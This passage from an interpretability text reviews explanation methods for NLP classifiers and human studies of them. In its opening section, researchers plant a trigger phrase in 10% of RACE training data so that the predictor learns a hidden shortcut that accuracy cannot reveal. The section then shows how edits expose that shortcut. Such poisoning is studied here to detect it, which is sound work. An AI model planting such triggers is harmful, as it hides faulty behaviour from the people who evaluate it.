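Ross and colleagues also tested MiCE on a shortcut they created. They found RACE training questions whose correct answer shares at least four consecutive words with a sentence in the passage, and put "It is interesting to note that" in front of that sentence. They did this to 10% of the training data, so that a predictor could learn to choose the answer nearest the phrase. The resulting predictor scored 84% on the test set, the same as a predictor trained on the unaltered data, so the fault could not be detected from accuracy.

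One passage is about a strict father whose four children all went to the same university. The predictor correctly answers "all" when asked how many went. MiCE changes the answer to "three" by inserting the planted phrase followed by a remark that three of them got good marks there, even though the passage still states that all of them went.

The phrase appeared in 17.2% of MiCE's edits. If someone reads n edits chosen at random, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − 0.172)ⁿ.

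| Edits read | Chance of never seeing the phrase | Chance of seeing it at most once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 79% |
| 10 | 15% | 47% |
| 16 | 5% | 21% |
| 26 | 1% | 5% |

The last column matters more because the phrase is ordinary English, and a reader who sees it only once has no reason to suspect anything. Someone who reads ten edits has nearly an even chance of missing the repetition. A program that counts phrases across a thousand edits would find about 172 copies, so it makes sense to count phrases first and then read the edits that contain unusually frequent ones.

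But the 17.2% doesn't measure how strongly the predictor relied on the phrase. MiCE's editor normally learns from the predictor's training texts, and if it did here, it would sometimes have written the phrase even if the phrase had no effect on the prediction. Ross and colleagues don't report how often the phrase appears in edits for the clean predictor. Deleting the phrase from each edit and checking whether the original answer returns would separate the predictor's reliance on the phrase from the editor's tendency to write it.

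They point out that attributions for these test passages would have missed the shortcut, since attributions score only text that is present. But a developer who scored the training passages could have found it, because one in ten contained the phrase. Edits are more useful when the shortcut is missing from the passages being explained, if the editor can write it.

### Group names in hate-speech classifiers

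Developers can use SOC scores both to find a shortcut and to retrain the predictor to rely on it less. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues did this in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) with BERT classifiers that treated the names of social groups as signs of hate speech.

Kennedy and colleagues trained their first classifier on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Annotators had marked 2,027 of the posts as hateful. The researchers chose 25 group words, including "muslim" and "black", from the words with the largest weights in a simple word-counting classifier. They then averaged BERT's SOC scores for each word over the test posts. "Muslim", "islam" and "mexican" were among the 20 words with the highest averages, which showed that BERT had learned the same associations as the simple classifier.

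To measure the harm, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing these words and assumed that none was hate speech, apart from quotations. The BERT classifier labelled about 22% of them as hate speech.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the ordinary training loss, φ(w) is the SOC score of a group name w, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over the group names in the text. Because SOC averages over different neighbouring words, the penalty mostly discourages a name's usual effect, and the classifier can still respond to the name in a hateful combination. A penalty on plain occlusion scores discourages both the usual effect and the response to hateful combinations.

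Kennedy and colleagues compared these penalties with deleting the group names from all texts. They repeated the experiment on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, using ten group words and 5,000 news articles. F1 combines the share of hate labels that are correct with the share of hateful texts the classifier finds. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Training method | Gab: F1 | News accuracy | Stormfront: F1 | News accuracy |
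|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% | 55.4 | 92.3% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% | 54.6 | 92.5% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4% | 53.8 | 95.4% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% | 55.6 | 93.9% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% | 55.0 | 95.4% |

With the stronger SOC penalty, the Gab classifier's false alarms on news fell from about 22% to 10%, while F1 fell by little more than one point. Deleting the names reduced false alarms about as much but lowered F1 by 4.5 points. No setting was best on both measures, so a developer has to decide how much missed hate speech to accept for fewer false alarms. F1 varied by about three points between runs of ordinary BERT, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

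The news articles are the important part of this evidence, because the penalty forces down the SOC scores for group names, so lower scores after retraining aren't evidence that the remedy worked. Words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" also rose into the top 20, from which Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned from the context of the names. But so did "stayed", "alive" and "ought", which have no obvious connection with hate speech, so the retrained classifier may have replaced the old shortcuts with some new ones.

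### Ranking pictures by trust

In these cases, developers used counts and retraining to confirm or correct a suspicion. The human evaluations of hierarchical attributions used different tasks. Jin and colleagues showed people several pictures explaining the same prediction and asked them to rank the pictures by how much each would make them trust the model. The highest-ranked picture scored 4 and the lowest scored 1.

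For film review sentences classified by BERT, people ranked SOC significantly higher than ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). All the methods' scores appeared on the same grammatical trees, so the ranking depended on the scores and not on how the words were grouped. For the LSTM that names relations between people and organisations, people ranked SCD first, significantly ahead of contextual decomposition and of scores for phrases shown alone (p < 10⁻⁶).

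Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that their methods help people trust a model's predictions. But the pictures in each set all explained the same prediction by the same model, so the model deserved the same trust whichever picture a person saw. People probably preferred pictures that showed "a breath of fresh air" as positive, as they would expect, so the ranking measures plausibility.

A good explanation should sometimes reduce trust. An accurate explanation of the Gab classifier would show that it treats "muslim" as strong evidence of hate speech, and a sensible reader would then trust the classifier less. In the ranking test, that explanation would rank below one that left the problem out. A fairer test would include wrong predictions and check whether people trust those less. Jin and colleagues generated explanations only for correct predictions on the relations task, so greater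 trust was always the right response.

### Guessing the label from five words

Chen and colleagues asked nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to guess a model's predictions for 100 film reviews. The workers saw each review with the highest-scoring word or phrase from each method, shortened to at most five words, and chose "positive", "negative" or "N/A" if they couldn't tell.

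| Method, explaining the LSTM | Guesses that matched the prediction |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 89% |
| LIME | 85% |
| Occlusion | 82% |
| SampleShapley | 78% |
| L-Shapley | 75% |
| C-Shapley | 73% |
| ACD | 68% |
| KernelSHAP | 56% |

The LSTM labelled 87% of reviews correctly, so someone who ignored the explanation and judged the review's sentiment would have matched about 87% of its predictions. HEDGE's 89% is hardly better. Chen and colleagues had no group that saw the reviews without explanations, so it is hard to tell whether HEDGE helped or the worst methods merely misled people.

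The phrase can also reveal the answer. HEDGE selects the phrase that, shown alone, pushes the model furthest towards its predicted label. When that phrase is "not a bad", a worker can guess "positive" without learning anything about how the model would classify another review. The workers never saw the hierarchy, so the experiment doesn't test whether seeing how words combine is useful.

HEDGE's score fell to 84% for a convolutional network and 75% for BERT, although BERT was the most accurate of the three models. Chen and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Alternatively, the method may pick less informative phrases for BERT, which may respond oddly to a few words among padding.

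### New reviews and altered reviews

An experiment has to test people on texts other than the ones it explains, because the explanations could give away the answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two such tests. In the first, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and guessed its predictions for new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and guessed again. In the second, they saw the model's prediction for an input and guessed what it would predict for an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one.

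Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs between right and wrong predictions, so that participants couldn't do well by giving the true label. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The students completed 39 tests and gave over 2,100 answers. Half the tasks used sentences from film reviews, and the others used census records from which a model predicted income.

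Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation in a test:

- LIME gave weights for five words.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a few words whose presence nearly always leads to the same prediction.
- Decision Boundary gave a minimal edit. It sampled altered versions of the input, chose the one that flipped the label with the fewest changes, and showed the model's margin after each change.
- Prototype showed the most similar known case. It came with its own neural network, so it couldn't explain an existing predictor.
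- The fifth combined the other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points after participants saw the explanations, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns combine film reviews and census records.

| Explanation | Film reviews, both tests | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
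| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

On film reviews, participants were right 62.7% of the time before they saw any explanation, and no method clearly improved on that. The only two clear gains in the study came from Prototype on altered inputs and LIME on census records (11.3 points). With twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one such result on average.

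The intervals are wide, so these results don't show that edits or word scores are useless. On film reviews, the true effect of edits could be anywhere from a 15-point loss to an 11-point gain. The edits also came from a simple sampling procedure, and an editor like MiCE's might write more informative ones.

Participants also rated the explanations' quality, and their ratings didn't predict which explanations helped them with altered inputs. The combined explanations were among the most highly rated but didn't clearly improve accuracy. This is direct evidence against using people's approval, or a ranking by trust, as a substitute for measuring what they can do with an explanation.

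### Rewriting hotel reviews

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to make the edits themselves. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task people get right only about 60% of the time. A simple word-weight classifier was right on 87.8% of the reviews and a BERT classifier on 89.8%. People have few firm ideas about what makes a review fake, so they can't predict the model's output just by doing the task themselves.

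Each participant first guessed the label for a review, then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident or changed its label. The edits had to keep the guest's experience the same, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but couldn't add a complaint about the staff. The model's confidence updated as they typed. Participants worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews so that they didn't have to remember what they had learned for long. Some groups saw highlights on the important words in the training reviews, but the test reviews had no highlights.

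The table compares the groups that worked with the simple classifier. The highlights showed its actual word weights.

| Measure | No highlights | Highlights during training |
|---|---|---|
| Label guessed correctly | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Training reviews flipped | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Test reviews flipped | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Fall in confidence, training | 8.0 points | 21.3 points |
| Fall in confidence, test | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |

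While people could see the highlighted weights, they flipped more than four times as many labels as the other group. On the test reviews, which had no highlights, the two groups flipped about the same share, and the difference in confidence was three points. The highlights therefore helped people with the review on screen, but they learned only a little that they could use on later reviews.

Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-weight classifier to imitate BERT. Participants who saw the classifier's weights, along with a list of its most influential words, could manipulate BERT significantly better than those without explanations. Highlights from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help people reduce BERT's confidence on the test reviews.

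This result supports using explanations of average behaviour. A word's weight in the imitation is the same for every review, so people can apply it to new texts, while a LIME score applies only to the text it was computed for. SOC scores also describe a phrase's usual effect, so they might help with the same task, but Arora and colleagues didn't test them. They also didn't show anyone finished edits, so we don't know from this experiment whether reading an edit is as useful as making one.

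More than 40% of the edits fell on highlighted words. Adding highlights to an editing tool will probably steer people away from other words that might matter.

### More confident, barely more accurate

Chatbot users usually get only the model's own account of its answer, without phrase scores or a tested edit. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such accounts help people predict the model's answers to altered questions. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require some background knowledge.

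Twenty-eight students saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the altered one. They then guessed again after also seeing GPT-4's explanation, which was either its step-by-step reasoning or a justification written after the answer. Language models chose the change freely for three of the seven kinds of altered question. The other four kinds followed set patterns, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. GPT-4 wrote the questions for one of these patterns, which uses an "if" clause to change an assumption behind the original question.

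Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain was only 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Accuracy rose most, by six points, on questions with an added fact, and fell by two points on questions that GPT-3.5 had altered. People always saw the explanation second, so some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the same question again.

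Participants' written reasons help explain the small gain. The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. In other cases, a convincing detail led people to abandon a correct guess. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also used language models as the guessers, and the gains look much larger. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1, averaged over explanations from three models. But these guessers could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. In one set of questions, GPT-3.5 guessed 56.6% of the time without explanations and 91.4% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it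 had tossed a coin whenever it declined, the overall gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

The people had to answer every time, so their two-point gain isn't comparable with the judges' gains. On the questions that both answered, the judge agreed with people only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two random guessers. A developer who wants to know whether an explanation helps users still has to test it on users.

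### Comparing an edit with a hierarchy

None of these experiments gave some people minimal edits and others a hierarchy for the same predictions. Hase and Bansal's comparison of Decision Boundary with LIME comes closest, but LIME scores single words. Jin and colleagues compared hierarchical displays with one another by how much people trusted them, and Chen and colleagues showed people only the top phrase from each hierarchy.

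Researchers could compare the two explanations directly by planting a shortcut in a predictor, so that they know what participants should find. One group would see edits, one a hierarchy, one both, and one only the predictions. Everyone would then predict the model's labels for new texts, half of them chosen so that the shortcut gives the wrong label. The groups should get equal reading time, because a hierarchy for a long review is much longer to read than a one-word edit.

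The test needs questions about both deleted phrases, which would favour the hierarchy, and inserted words, which would favour the edits. With accuracy around 63%, it would also need about 1,500 independent answers per group to reliably detect a five-point difference between two groups. Hase and Bansal collected about 200 for each method on film reviews.
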